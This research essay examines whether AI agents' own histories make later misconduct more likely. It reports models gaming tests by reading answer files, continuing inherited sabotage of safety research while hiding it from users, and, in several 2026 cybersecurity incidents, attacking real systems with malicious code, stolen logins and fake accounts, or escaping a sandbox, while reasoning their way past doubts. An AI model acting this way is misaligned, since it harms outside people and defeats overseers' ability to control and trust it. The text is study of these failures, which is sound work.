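A model can thus learn from the consequences of its action, but not from the fact that it acted. In a coding project, θ might be whether the user would accept an edited test. An agent makes the same mistake as the model with the boxes if it edits a test and later treats its own edit as evidence that such edits are acceptable.

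The mistake is harmless when the context already reveals θ, because the action then adds no information. A clear rule about edited tests might therefore limit self-copying while it stays in the context. Ortega and colleagues also show that suitable training can teach a model to treat its own actions differently from other data.

The training that turns a text predictor into an assistant changes how the model processes its own output. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) had five chat models read their own and one another's answers to the same 20 prompts. They measured entropy, which is low when a model is nearly sure what the next token will be, and found that each model had the lowest entropy when reading its own answers. The version of Llama 3.1 70B without assistant training showed no such difference. The effect was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters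 and largest in those with about 70 billion.

Recognising its own text could help a model discount its past actions or make it more committed to them. G. and Lindsey measured certainty about words rather than conduct, so their results fit either possibility. Their results also suggest that a history written by another model may affect an agent differently from its own. This is a problem because most experiments on this question use artificial or borrowed histories.

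### Errors that lead to more errors

The clearest evidence that models copy their past conduct comes from an arithmetic task. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers from −99 to 99. On every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Almost all the models got the first turn right nearly every time. But even Qwen3-32B, the best of the first group tested, had less than a 50% chance of getting all of the first 15 turns right.

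The models also became less accurate at individual turns as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model properly updated its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so one mistake did not make every later turn count as wrong. In Serval's ledger task, by contrast, the model carried an altered count forward but kept adding to it correctly.

To find out why accuracy fell over many turns, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower than at the first turn, so the length of the context reduced accuracy by itself. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose. They call this second effect self-conditioning.

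Larger models stayed accurate for more turns. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which all have more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but their accuracy still fell as the researchers added errors to it. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a larger model is better at predicting what is likely to come next in its context, including another mistake.

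With reasoning switched on, however, Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. Their reasoning never referred back to their previous answers. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce the correct answer rather than the most likely continuation. Alternatively, earlier turns may have influenced them less because the set-up removed their reasoning from those turns.

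Simpler remedies worked less well. Models without this training still copied errors when prompted to reason step by step. Asking the Gemma 3 models to check their previous total helped at first, but the extra text soon filled their context. The same request made little difference to the Qwen3 reasoning models, which sometimes made new mistakes while checking. Deleting all but the most recent turns helped, but this only works when an agent does not need the earlier ones.

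Most leading agents now reason before they act, so they may be largely immune to copying arithmetic errors, but they may still copy shortcuts. Codex keeps the model's reasoning in its context during a run, so the model's justification for the first shortcut may still be there when a second becomes available. A model can also rework an arithmetic problem from scratch, but whether a workaround is acceptable is often less clear, and the model may decide by looking at what it did before.

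Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in failed agent runs that other researchers had annotated. They estimate that the failures resembled self-conditioning in about 20% of cases on GAIA (a test of general assistants), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks). In one WebShop run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. But an agent may also repeat a failed approach because it can't find a better one, and failed runs alone don't show how often agents recover from the same mistakes.

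### Is gaming "addictive"?

The ten-game Wordle experiment by Roth and colleagues resembles gaming more closely, since the model could repeatedly read the answer from a file. In 20 runs each, GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often started reading the answers only after several games and then rarely stopped. Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 never read the answers in this set-up. The prompt told the models they could use the file system and did not forbid opening other files.

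A model with a fixed willingness to game could produce this "addictive" pattern. Suppose it has a 10% chance of finding the file with the answer in each game and always reads the answer once it has found it. Over many ten-game runs, it would read the answer in 41% of all games and in 100% of the games after its first reading.

In one published excerpt that supports this explanation, Gemini noted that a decrypted file had helped it in the previous game and set out to see whether the same approach would work again. Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 provide better evidence, because they always read the answer when the prompt gave its location. Knowing the location was enough for them to read it the first time in a run, when they had no earlier reading to copy. However, the three models in the ten-game analysis may have behaved differently.

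Another possibility is that some runs were prone to gaming from the start. If half the runs had a 90% chance of a reading in every game and the other half had none, the overall rate would be 45% and the rate after a first reading would be 90%. But then 90% of the prone runs would have their first reading in the first game. Roth and colleagues observed a delay before the first reading, so this cannot be the whole explanation. Runs could still differ in how soon the model starts to explore the files.

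Roth and colleagues also argue that the repetition shows the models were exploiting the file deliberately. That is convincing, but a model can deliberately open a file many times without becoming more inclined to do so. The first time a model reads the file, it also wins the game and receives no penalty, so it learns that the answer is genuine and that opening the file is safe.

Their software could support a better test, because their version of Wordle can also contain a bug that completes a short guess with letters from the secret word. A researcher could include the answer file in only half the runs, remove it after five games, and then tell every agent about the bug. If the agents that had access to the file exploited the bug more often, knowledge of the file's location could not explain the difference, so earlier gaming would have made a new kind of gaming more likely.

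### Carrying on another model's sabotage

A model's history can also contain misconduct it did not commit. In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, published in April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested four Claude models as research agents inside simulated AI companies. The full set of 297 scenarios included research that would threaten the tested model's continued operation.

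In the unprompted test, the tested model began a task with no earlier misconduct in its context. For the continuation test, a separate model produced runs in which an agent reasoned about sabotaging the research and began to do so. The institute cut these runs off at various points and had the tested model continue them. Language models graded the results, and people reviewed them.

| Model | Sabotage without a prompt | Active continuation of sabotage |
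|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (pre-release) | 0% | 0% |

When their history contained sabotage, three of the models behaved in ways that the institute never saw otherwise. But even Mythos Preview declined to continue the sabotage in 93% of cases, so a history of sabotage was far from enough to determine what it did next.

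The histories may also have made sabotage easier. An agent in the continuation test only has to follow a plan already under way, while an agent starting afresh has to think of a way to undermine the research. To separate the two effects, a tester could leave the same half-finished sabotage in the project's files but attribute it to someone else. If models continued it less often in that case, appearing to have started the sabotage themselves would be part of why they continue it.

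Mythos Preview was also more likely to hide what it was doing. When the history contained reasoning about sabotage and the model carried on, its private reasoning did not match what it told the user 65% of the time, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. All three models received the same kind of history, so copying alone does not explain the gap. The institute does not know the cause.

A model might resist such a history because it suspects a test. When asked, all four models could reliably tell the institute's scenarios from real use. Kirk, Souly and colleagues, who ran the study, add that Opus 4.7 was notably more likely than the others to raise the possibility of a test unprompted, which makes its 0% result less reassuring. The models seldom noticed that another model had written their history, although *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that frontier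 models can detect this more often than chance.

Deliberate sabotage is also more serious than most gaming. A model might refuse to continue sabotage but still repeat a hard-coded answer from its own earlier work, so these rates are a poor guide to how often a model would repeat a small shortcut.

### Drifting away from a goal

Two studies followed agents managing investments over dozens of steps. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Arike, Donoway and colleagues instructed each agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each stock served only one of these goals. News articles and emails pushed the agent towards the other goal without directly telling it to switch.

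They measured drift by comparing each run with one that had no such pressure:

drift = share of the budget spent on the right stocks without pressure − share spent on them with pressure.

If an agent put 80% of its budget into the right stocks without pressure and 60% under pressure, the score was 0.2. When the prompt only stated that the goal was profit, four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 after 30 steps. A more emphatic prompt telling the agent to ignore emissions completely almost eliminated this drift.

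The emphatic prompt worked less well when the agent had to change course. In another experiment, the agent's main goal was to reduce emissions, but it first had to pursue profit as a means to that goal. GPT-4o mini struggled to switch back after 16 steps of seeking profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens. In the hardest conditions, however, it did not always sell enough of the stocks it already held.

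Arike and colleagues then tested whether distance from the original instructions caused the drift. They replaced the profit-seeking phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. With one exception, the agents drifted much less than after the real history. The researchers next kept the user's messages but replaced all the agent's replies with random strings, and drift increased with the number of replies.

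This suggests that the agents were copying the pattern of their earlier replies. But an agent that copies gibberish can't trade, so it gets the highest drift score without adopting a different goal. Most correlations between this test and ordinary drift were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence suggestive.

Copying earlier actions can also prevent drift. Arike and colleagues point out that an agent under pressure can keep pursuing its goal by repeating its early trades. The same habit causes drift when the situation calls for a different response. An agent that starts a coding task honestly may therefore be more likely to stay honest, at least until repeated failure forces it to look for another approach.

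Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the investment experiment with newer models. Apart from small fluctuations, none of the newer models drifted during 30 steps of pressure. They then had each model continue from a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the drift and generally increased it. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently recovered.

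Some of this apparent drift came from models failing to undo GPT-4o mini's earlier actions. In a related experiment that required a change of goal, most models spent new money on the right stocks but didn't sell the wrong ones they had inherited. In the takeover experiment, GPT-5-mini recovered reliably only when the prompt stated that the whole budget, including stocks it already held, had to serve the goal. An agent that takes over a project with a rigged test might similarly write legitimate code from then on but leave the rigged test in place.

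Menon and colleagues also tested models on their own histories. After a model had pursued profit for 15 steps, they rewrote its original instructions to make emissions the goal and let it continue for ten more. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, while the reasoning version of Sonnet 4.5 and the GPT and Gemini models mostly switched. The edit made it look as if the model had been ignoring its instructions all along, so some models may have kept to the old goal because the context was confusing.

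The effect depended heavily on the task. In a simulated emergency room, agents were assigned to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, but were pressured to treat the sickest first. When the newer models took over from GPT-4o mini under this pressure, all except Qwen3-235B largely returned to the assigned goal. The researchers suggest that sorting a queue leaves less room for confusion than managing a portfolio. The samples were small, with ten repetitions of each investment experiment and five of each hospital experiment.

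Both studies tested goals that the researchers gave in a prompt, not trained dispositions. A trained disposition might outlast a prompted goal, or it might weaken more easily because nothing in the context states it.

The studies offer only mixed hints about which is more likely. Arike and colleagues found that pressure worked best when it appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers train into their models. In those cases, training seems to have helped pull the agent away from its instructions. In the emergency room, though, most of the newer models kept putting insured patients first even as sicker patients died, so an explicit instruction could also outweigh the values one would expect training to instil.

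### Changes of persona

A model might also drift by gradually ceasing to act as the assistant that its developer trained. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for signs of this in the internal activations of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play up to 275 roles, such as a consultant, a jester or a ghost, and also answer the same questions as itself. The difference between the two sets of activations gave them a direction:

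Assistant Axis = average activations as the default assistant − average activations in the other roles.

A high position on this axis means the model is close to its usual assistant persona. The researchers tracked this position in simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The models moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. In coding and writing conversations, they drifted only slightly and stayed within the normal range.

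The latest user message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the next response fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous response. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends mostly on what the user has just written, rather than on where it was before. This is not what we would expect if the persona reinforced itself from turn to turn. Sofroniew and colleagues similarly found that emotions mostly reflected the text at hand.

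Drift from the assistant persona can still be dangerous. Lu and colleagues asked a model to play a role and then asked it a harmful question. The further the role had moved the model from the assistant end, the more likely it was to give a harmful answer, with a correlation between 0.39 and 0.52. Responses near the assistant end were rarely harmful.

The researchers also tested a way to hold a model in place, called activation capping. If h is the model's activation, v the Assistant Axis and τ the lowest position they allow, they replace h with

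h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

The term ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's current position. The formula raises it to τ when it falls below τ and otherwise leaves it unchanged. In two of the models, capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that used role-play to get around safety training, without lowering performance on a set of standard tests.

These results make a change of persona an unlikely explanation for gaming in short coding conversations. Long agent runs could be different, since they may contain hundreds of error messages and few or no new user messages. Lu and colleagues did not study such runs or measure gaming. A model could rig a test while its activations remained typical of a methodical, helpful assistant, and capping would then not stop it.

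## Long runs examined step by step

Several times in 2026, AI agents working on simulated security exercises attacked real computer systems. Researchers investigated by pausing the stored runs at many points, questioning the models and replaying key moments with parts of the history changed. Although the agents were not gaming tests, these methods can show how a model's judgement and conduct change over hundreds of actions.

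Anthropic's September 2026 assessment covers four such incidents, each involving a different Claude model. In every case the model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which an agent has to break into a simulated target and retrieve hidden text. The instructions ruled out internet access, but a configuration error had left the model connected. The instructions did not list which systems it could attack. The incidents comprised seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work. A search of about 481 million records found no others of similar severity. These runs came to light because they went wrong, so they can show how a failure develops but not how often one occurs.

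### Claude Mythos 5 over 1,881 actions

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 reached the real internet around action 30. By action 69 it had decided to publish malicious software in a public repository, expecting the simulated target to install it. It then spent most of the run trying to get an account there. The model published the software around action 1,400, and 15 outside machines installed it, all of them probably scanners that security companies use to check new software. One scanner leaked its login details, and the model used them to enter the security company's database. It was preparing another malicious package when the session ended.

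The model briefly recognised what it was doing. At action 81 it noticed that the repository's protection against automated sign-ups looked like the real internet. At action 82 it wrote that publishing there would be a real attack and not acceptable, but then decided the internet was probably simulated and carried on.

Anthropic's researchers paused the run at different points and questioned the model. The share of answers acknowledging possible harm fell from a peak of 88% to around 60%, held there until action 170, and then dropped sharply to about 15% by action 250. It fell almost to zero at the first compaction, near action 870, stayed there while the model published the software, and settled around 30% after the second compaction.

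The evidence does not seem to have justified the model's change of answer. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 judged 79% of the tool results to be real, but the model in the run treated the results as part of the simulation at 72% of its actions and ignored the question of whether they were real at nearly all the others. It even explained the security scanners as scripted parts of the exercise.

Some of this gap is reasonable. The instructions had ruled out internet access, which was a good reason to suspect a simulation, but the fresh copies did not know this because they had no earlier context. The model in the run had that reason from the start, though, so the reason cannot explain why its answers changed. The 79% is also an average over the whole run, and the results that arrived between actions 170 and 250 might have looked less real than earlier ones.

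Anthropic uses the term "biased reasoning" for how the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified what it was already doing. This could happen within a single exchange. When the model admitted some chance of real harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of cases it withdrew the admission and insisted that the environment was simulated, and it stopped or scaled back in only 7%. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was going ahead, it called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1–2% or less.

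A long run gives the model many chances to make this kind of adjustment, and each conclusion stays in the context, where later steps can build on it. That could explain much of the decline before the first compaction. Researchers could test this by deleting the model's earlier conclusions from the record and asking the question again.

The answers may also overstate how much the model's judgement changed. The researchers used a tool that translates a model's internal activations into ordinary language. At 44 of the 234 actions where the model explicitly called its environment simulated, the translation indicated that the environment was real, though the model had not written this. Such translations can be wrong, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence. If the translations are right, the model kept some awareness of the risk but became less likely to acknowledge it.

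In the resampling test described earlier, the model's admissions had little effect on its actions. Hints that the internet was real did not deter it. It abandoned the upload only when a tool result included an explicit statement that the model had reached a live machine on the public internet. With that statement present, the model abandoned the original upload in every replay, but in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

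### How quickly a reminder loses its effect

Anthropic suspected that Mythos 5 continued its harmful actions mainly because it had already started. To test this, the researchers inserted a user message into the record near those actions, telling the model to interact only with the systems named in its task. They then varied how many of the model's own turns came between this reminder and the point where it next had to act.

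| Turns between the reminder and the next action | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| No reminder given | 0% |
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |

A single intervening turn accounted for most of the decline. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in two other incidents.

The growing length of the context is an unlikely cause, because three turns add very little to the dozens or hundreds of actions it already holds. The model may simply give special weight to the latest message. It may also have copied its own apparent behaviour. The intervening turns came from the original run, which had no reminder, so the edited record seemed to show the model ignoring an order to stop. That would resemble the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found in arithmetic.

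Replays with neutral turns would help separate these explanations. If the model still stopped in 90% of replays after three turns of permitted work, the decline would probably be due to the model copying its own misconduct rather than to distance from the reminder.

The experiment does not show that reminders wear off this fast in practice. A model that received the message during a live run would usually stop at once, leaving no further attack turns for it to copy. The 40% figure applies to a model that has apparently ignored the instruction three times. If gaming works the same way, an instruction should work much better before the model has broken it than afterwards.

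### A model that lost its target

Another incident involved an unreleased research model, roughly as capable as Mythos 5. It worked on its assigned target for more than 470 actions, until the target shut down automatically after 24 hours. While looking for the missing target, the model reached the internet and used about 50,000 tokens testing whether it was the real one. The model concluded that it was inside a sealed replica, mistook neighbouring machines for other competitors' targets and broke into one. At action 1,238 it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

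That good ending was largely luck. When Anthropic replayed the run from the moment of recognition, the model stopped the attack within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. Whether it would have stopped eventually depends on how closely its decisions were linked. If each block of ten actions had an independent 5.5% chance of ending the attack, half of the continuations would have stopped within about 120 actions and 94% within 500. If the same mistaken belief guided every decision, the model might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which of these cases is closer to the truth.

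This model's conduct followed its stated judgement much more closely than Mythos 5's did. It stood down in every replay when the researchers began its next piece of reasoning with a statement that the environment was real, in none when they began it with a statement that the environment was simulated, and in 14% when the opening was neutral. If the judgement of a model like this drifted, its conduct would readily drift too.

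The model's judgement was biased before it attacked any outside system. Fresh copies of the model judged that 66% of the evidence it had gathered about the internet pointed to a real one, but the model had labelled only 31% that way. When the researchers replayed its deliberation, it again concluded in 75% of replays that the internet was simulated. Earlier attacks on outsiders cannot explain this bias, but pressure to finish the task might.

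An experiment with changed instructions supports that explanation. The researchers told the model that if a failure in the environment had made the task impossible, it could end the task with a command and a valid reason, without penalty. The model gave up within four turns in every replay that started when it found its target gone, but within ten turns in only 40% of replays that started from its deliberation about the internet.

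The drop from 100% to 40% may have occurred because the model became less convinced that the task was impossible, even if it was just as willing to stop. The exit applied only to a task that the model could no longer complete, and by the later point it had found a whole network to search. The drop does look like drift in conduct over a little more than a hundred actions, since the model had the same exit and the same dead target at both points.

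Likewise, GPT-5 gamed far less on ImpossibleBench when it could hand a flawed task back to a human. The fourth incident in Anthropic's assessment shows what can happen when an exit fails. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target, recognised that the exercise had become impossible and tried to end it, but a configuration error stopped the command from working. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run, but it also broke into an outsider's machine, which it mistook for part of the exercise.

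### Judgement and conduct

Mythos 5 settled on its harmful plan less than 4% of the way into its run, and most of its later actions carried out that plan. Entering a security company's database was more serious than trying to open an account, but the model could do it only after the company's scanner leaked the login details. The run therefore gives little evidence that the model became more willing to do harm, although its answers to the same question changed a great deal.

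Claude Opus 4.7's conduct changed much later. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model spent about 1,800 actions attacking its simulated target without success. It then searched more widely, found a real company with nearly the same name and attacked that instead, downloading user data and deleting an account. Three other runs went much the same way. Repeated failure may have made the model less careful, but the timing fits equally well with the model having been willing to attack the company all along, because it had not known about the company before. As with Opus 4.6's search for the BrowseComp answers, showing the company to a fresh copy of the model at the start would help distinguish these explanations.

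Opus 4.7 described the company as real in 89% of its answers, so it had not persuaded itself that the company was simulated. But in 75% of its answers it also claimed permission to access the system. When the researchers asked who had granted that permission, it admitted every time that its actions were not permitted. In replays, it went on to access the company's system 69% of the time. A notice on that system forbidding access lowered this to 23%, and a firm prohibition in a user message lowered it to zero, even though the model had already taken 1,800 actions.

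All these replays start from a record that already contains the model's earlier steps, so they are a better measure of whether it continues an attack than of whether it would begin one. By action 67, for instance, Mythos 5 had used login details from the exercise to reach the internet. Changes in conduct are also harder to attribute when agents share messages. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes about 1,200 OpenAI agents that shared a message board around the time of an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. A change in one agent's conduct could have come from other agents' messages rather than from its own run.

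These exercises also asked the models to attack something, which ordinary coding tasks do not, and Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. But biased reasoning does accompany gaming. In the reinforcement learning of five recent Claude models, an automated classifier flagged roughly 2% to 4% of episodes as ones in which the model recognised a constraint and then justified getting around it. In Mythos 5's training, the most common argument, in 42% of flagged episodes, was that the tests would not check for the violation. In another 16%, the model guessed what the answer key contained, and in 13% it found a loophole. These figures do not show whether the habit grows stronger during a run.

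### A second investigation of Mythos 5

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident with Mythos 5 in July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had given models internet access and disabled some safety filters to measure what the models could do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs.

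XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the worst of these runs. After permitted methods failed, the model tried to get malicious code into the project of a real developer who had nothing to do with the exercise, and used fake accounts to press for approval. Another developer warned that the code was malicious, but the model kept trying until it ran out of tokens. The project never accepted the code.

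Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, examined this run for the institute. They compacted the record at the point where the model was about to submit its code, then edited the summary to make it clearer that the developer was real and unrelated to the exercise. They added up to 16 such clarifications and let the model continue for up to 50 turns with simulated tools. Separately, they asked it about the developer and the scope of the exercise.

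After about four clarifications, the model was more likely than not to acknowledge that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers added a section with an explicit instruction not to attack, it still continued the attack in 3 of 25 runs.

The researchers also questioned Mythos 5 after every turn of the 25 runs with all 16 clarifications. As the attack went on, the model claimed more often that the developer was simulated, and it gave more invalid reasons for this. One common reason was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which is what one would expect from a human developer using such an assistant. Every invalid reason they recorded favoured a simulation.

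This is stronger evidence of drift in judgement than the curve from Anthropic's run, because Järviniemi and colleagues also checked what evidence the model had found. They had Claude Opus 5 review the tool results without seeing Mythos 5's reasoning. It judged that the results counted against a link between the developer and the exercise in 18 of the 25 runs, favoured neither view in 6 and supported a link in 1. In most runs, then, Mythos 5's answers moved against the evidence within 50 turns. A comparison with runs in which the model spent the same number of turns on permitted work would show whether the attack itself caused the change.

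Compaction may help entrench such a mistaken judgement. The original summary called the people in the model's plan "personas" and used the word "sim", so after compaction the model would have read its own guess as fact. The researchers replaced these words before running their experiments. Something similar may have happened at the first compaction in Anthropic's run, when acknowledgement of harm fell almost to zero. The rise after the second compaction would fit a summary that left out some of the earlier conclusions.

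Models other than Mythos 5 also showed a gap between answers and actions. Six of the seven models in the main comparison, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, often attacked in conditions where, when asked, they acknowledged that this would harm real people. But when models were asked only whether the developer was real, the gap was clear in just three, all versions of Claude. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may carry over less well to difficult long tasks than to direct questions. If so, the gap would reflect poor coverage in training and could exist from the first step of a task, without any drift.

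XenoSpectrum also reports that recognising harm early made attacks less likely, but attacks almost never stopped once they had begun. This fits Anthropic's momentum effect, but it could also arise without momentum, because the runs that reach an attack are mostly those in which the model was most inclined to attack. The institute and Anthropic discussed their findings as they worked, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between entirely separate teams would be.

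### Better training or awareness of the test

Both organisations found that Claude models released after Mythos 5 behaved better than it did. Järviniemi and colleagues placed eight models in 100 simulated exercises that each began with a summary of earlier failed attempts. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 8% for the older Opus 4.8, 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. In Anthropic's own simulated exercises, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. But the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 did so in only 21% and 22%, so the newer models look better on that test mainly because Mythos 5 did so badly.

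Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may explain the improvement. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with a few exercises that taught the model to respect boundaries, for example by rewarding it for accepting that a task was impossible. It released the version without them, partly because employees found it more usable, and now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake. In a later experiment, the researchers resumed training from a midway checkpoint with a larger set of such exercises. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, the resulting model averaged 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model and 5.2 for the checkpoint.

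The institute is less sure, because the newer Claude models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment than Mythos 5, which raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. The newer models may have held back because they recognised the test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites related figures from Anthropic's broader audits. Readings of the models' internal activity linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 32% of audit records for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 43% for the later Mythos 5.2. As cheema points out, Anthropic offers little or no estimate of whether this awareness improved or worsened Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or by how much.

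A model tends to behave well when it suspects an alignment test, but it may attack more freely when it believes its surroundings are simulated, because it thinks nobody can be hurt. In Anthropic's exercises, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after describing the environment as simulated. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of the institute's runs, but called its tool results fabricated in 89% of the runs, so the 32% may overstate what it would do on the real internet.

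The training experiment is the best evidence on either side because both versions of Mythos 5 came from the same checkpoint, but the extra exercises could have made the model better at recognising tests as well as less biased. Replays of Anthropic's real incidents also provide some support for training, since those records contain genuine traces of the internet and should look less like a test. At the decision points in three stored runs, Mythos 5.1 declined to proceed about 75% to 85% of the time. Opus 5 was far less consistent, always declining in the Mythos 5 run but almost never in the research model's run, where it had to decide whether to attack the neighbouring machines.

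## What short tests can and cannot show

Even a model whose disposition never changes can pass a short test and then game in a long run. Suppose a tester runs an agent 300 times for 20 steps each and sees no gaming. If the agent has the same chance h of gaming at each step, the chance of seeing none in 6,000 steps is (1 − h)⁶⁰⁰⁰, which falls below 5% once h exceeds about 0.05%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that h is at most about 0.05%. But if h is 0.05%, the chance that the agent games at least once in 2,000 steps is 1 − 0.9995²⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

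The limit is weak because 6,000 steps equal only three long runs. Lowering it from 63% to 5% would take about 117,000 clean steps, which is either 5,840 short runs or 59 long ones, but only the long runs contain any steps after the twentieth.

Tests need to cover later steps if the risk of gaming can change with the agent's history. A model might never game in its first 20 steps and then have a 0.5% chance of gaming at each later step. It would pass any number of 20-step tests but game in almost every 2,000-step run. Testers can't use short runs to rule out such a model unless they have some other reason to believe that late steps resemble early ones.

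Short tests can also end before an opportunity appears. The long-running model that OpenAI described in July 2026 had instructions to post the results of one internal test only on Slack, a messaging service. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment it worked in, and then uploaded the results to a public code repository. A half-hour test would have recorded no breach. This is not clear evidence of drift, because the model may have been willing from the start to break out. Still, OpenAI concluded that tests should match the length of real runs.

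Published results have the same statistical limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 exploited none of the standard tasks in Thaman's Reward Hacking Benchmark, but the 95% confidence intervals for their exploit rates extended to 1.3%. At that rate, a model given 100 such tasks would have a 73% chance of exploiting at least one. On the harder versions, Opus 4.5's measured rate was 1.2%.

### Short tasks compared with long ones

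One way to look for drift is to compare gaming on short and long tasks. Zhao and colleagues did this with 30 programs, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. They measured the gap between an agent's pass rates on visible and hidden tests. The 90th percentile of this gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000.

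But program size explained only about a fifth of the variation, and deliberate exploits were rare. Zhao and colleagues attribute the trend mainly to the connections between features, which multiply faster than the visible tests as a program grows. A larger program would then have a larger gap even if the agent's disposition stayed the same.

They also tracked the gap across steps of the search for a better program, which holds the task constant. For Codex and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the gap started small and grew. But the gap cannot exceed the visible score, so the genuine compiler, which passed 53% of the visible tests, could not have had as large a gap as the fake one. Some of the growth may therefore reflect rising visible scores rather than a greater tendency to game the tests.

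The gap also depends on which tests the agent can see. When the researchers added visible tests that combined several features, the gap for a database program fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap for the C compiler rose by 25 points.

Thaman's chains of tasks have a similar problem. In chains of five tasks, exploit rates averaged 8.1% for the main tasks but only 2.3% for simpler ones, so the content of the tasks mattered a great deal even at the same chain length. The most common exploit in the chains was to fabricate the output of an earlier task instead of doing the work, which is impossible without an earlier task.

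In chains longer than five tasks, the rate levelled off or fell slightly. If the risk per task were constant, the rate would have risen from 8% at five tasks to about 11% at seven. But Thaman ran only five chains of each length per model, or about 65 per length across all 13 models, so chance could easily hide a difference of that size.

A task that takes a person longer does not always produce a longer agent run. Khanal and colleagues estimated the number of tool calls separately from human working time because the two can diverge widely.

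The mix of tasks in a benchmark can create a convincing but false pattern. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, examined a safety benchmark with 24,000 agent runs. Among the runs in which malicious content led the agent to act unsafely, the content had arrived in a reply from an online service 84.9% of the time, but 84.6% of the labelled tasks used that route. After adjustment for other differences, the odds of an unsafe action were 1.15 times as high for this route as for others, with a confidence interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data did not show that the route mattered.

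Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that anyone who attributes an agent's behaviour to its history should test the claim directly. The tester would freeze a run partway through, change only the history that the agent sees, and let the run continue. This takes far fewer new steps than a full run, but the tester still has to obtain a history to use.

### Prefilled histories

The method that takes the least compute is to place a prepared record of earlier steps in the context, offer the model a choice and observe what it does. A tester can examine step 1,000 without running the 999 before it. Repeating the test enough times can show whether a particular kind of history changes the next choice. The arithmetic experiments on copied errors and the UK AI Security Institute's tests of continued sabotage used this method.

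*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) reports a more careful version. The researchers chose tasks that an agent solved between 20% and 80% of the time, so they had recordings of both successful and failed runs. For each agent and task, they copied part of a recorded run into the context of a new run and let the agent continue. The copied part was either the first one or two turns or all but the last one or two.

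To study gaming, a tester could sort the recordings by whether the agent took a shortcut. Comparing recordings of the same agent on the same task would rule out the agent and the task as explanations for any difference. The recordings could still differ in other ways. For example, an agent that took a shortcut may also have failed more often beforehand.
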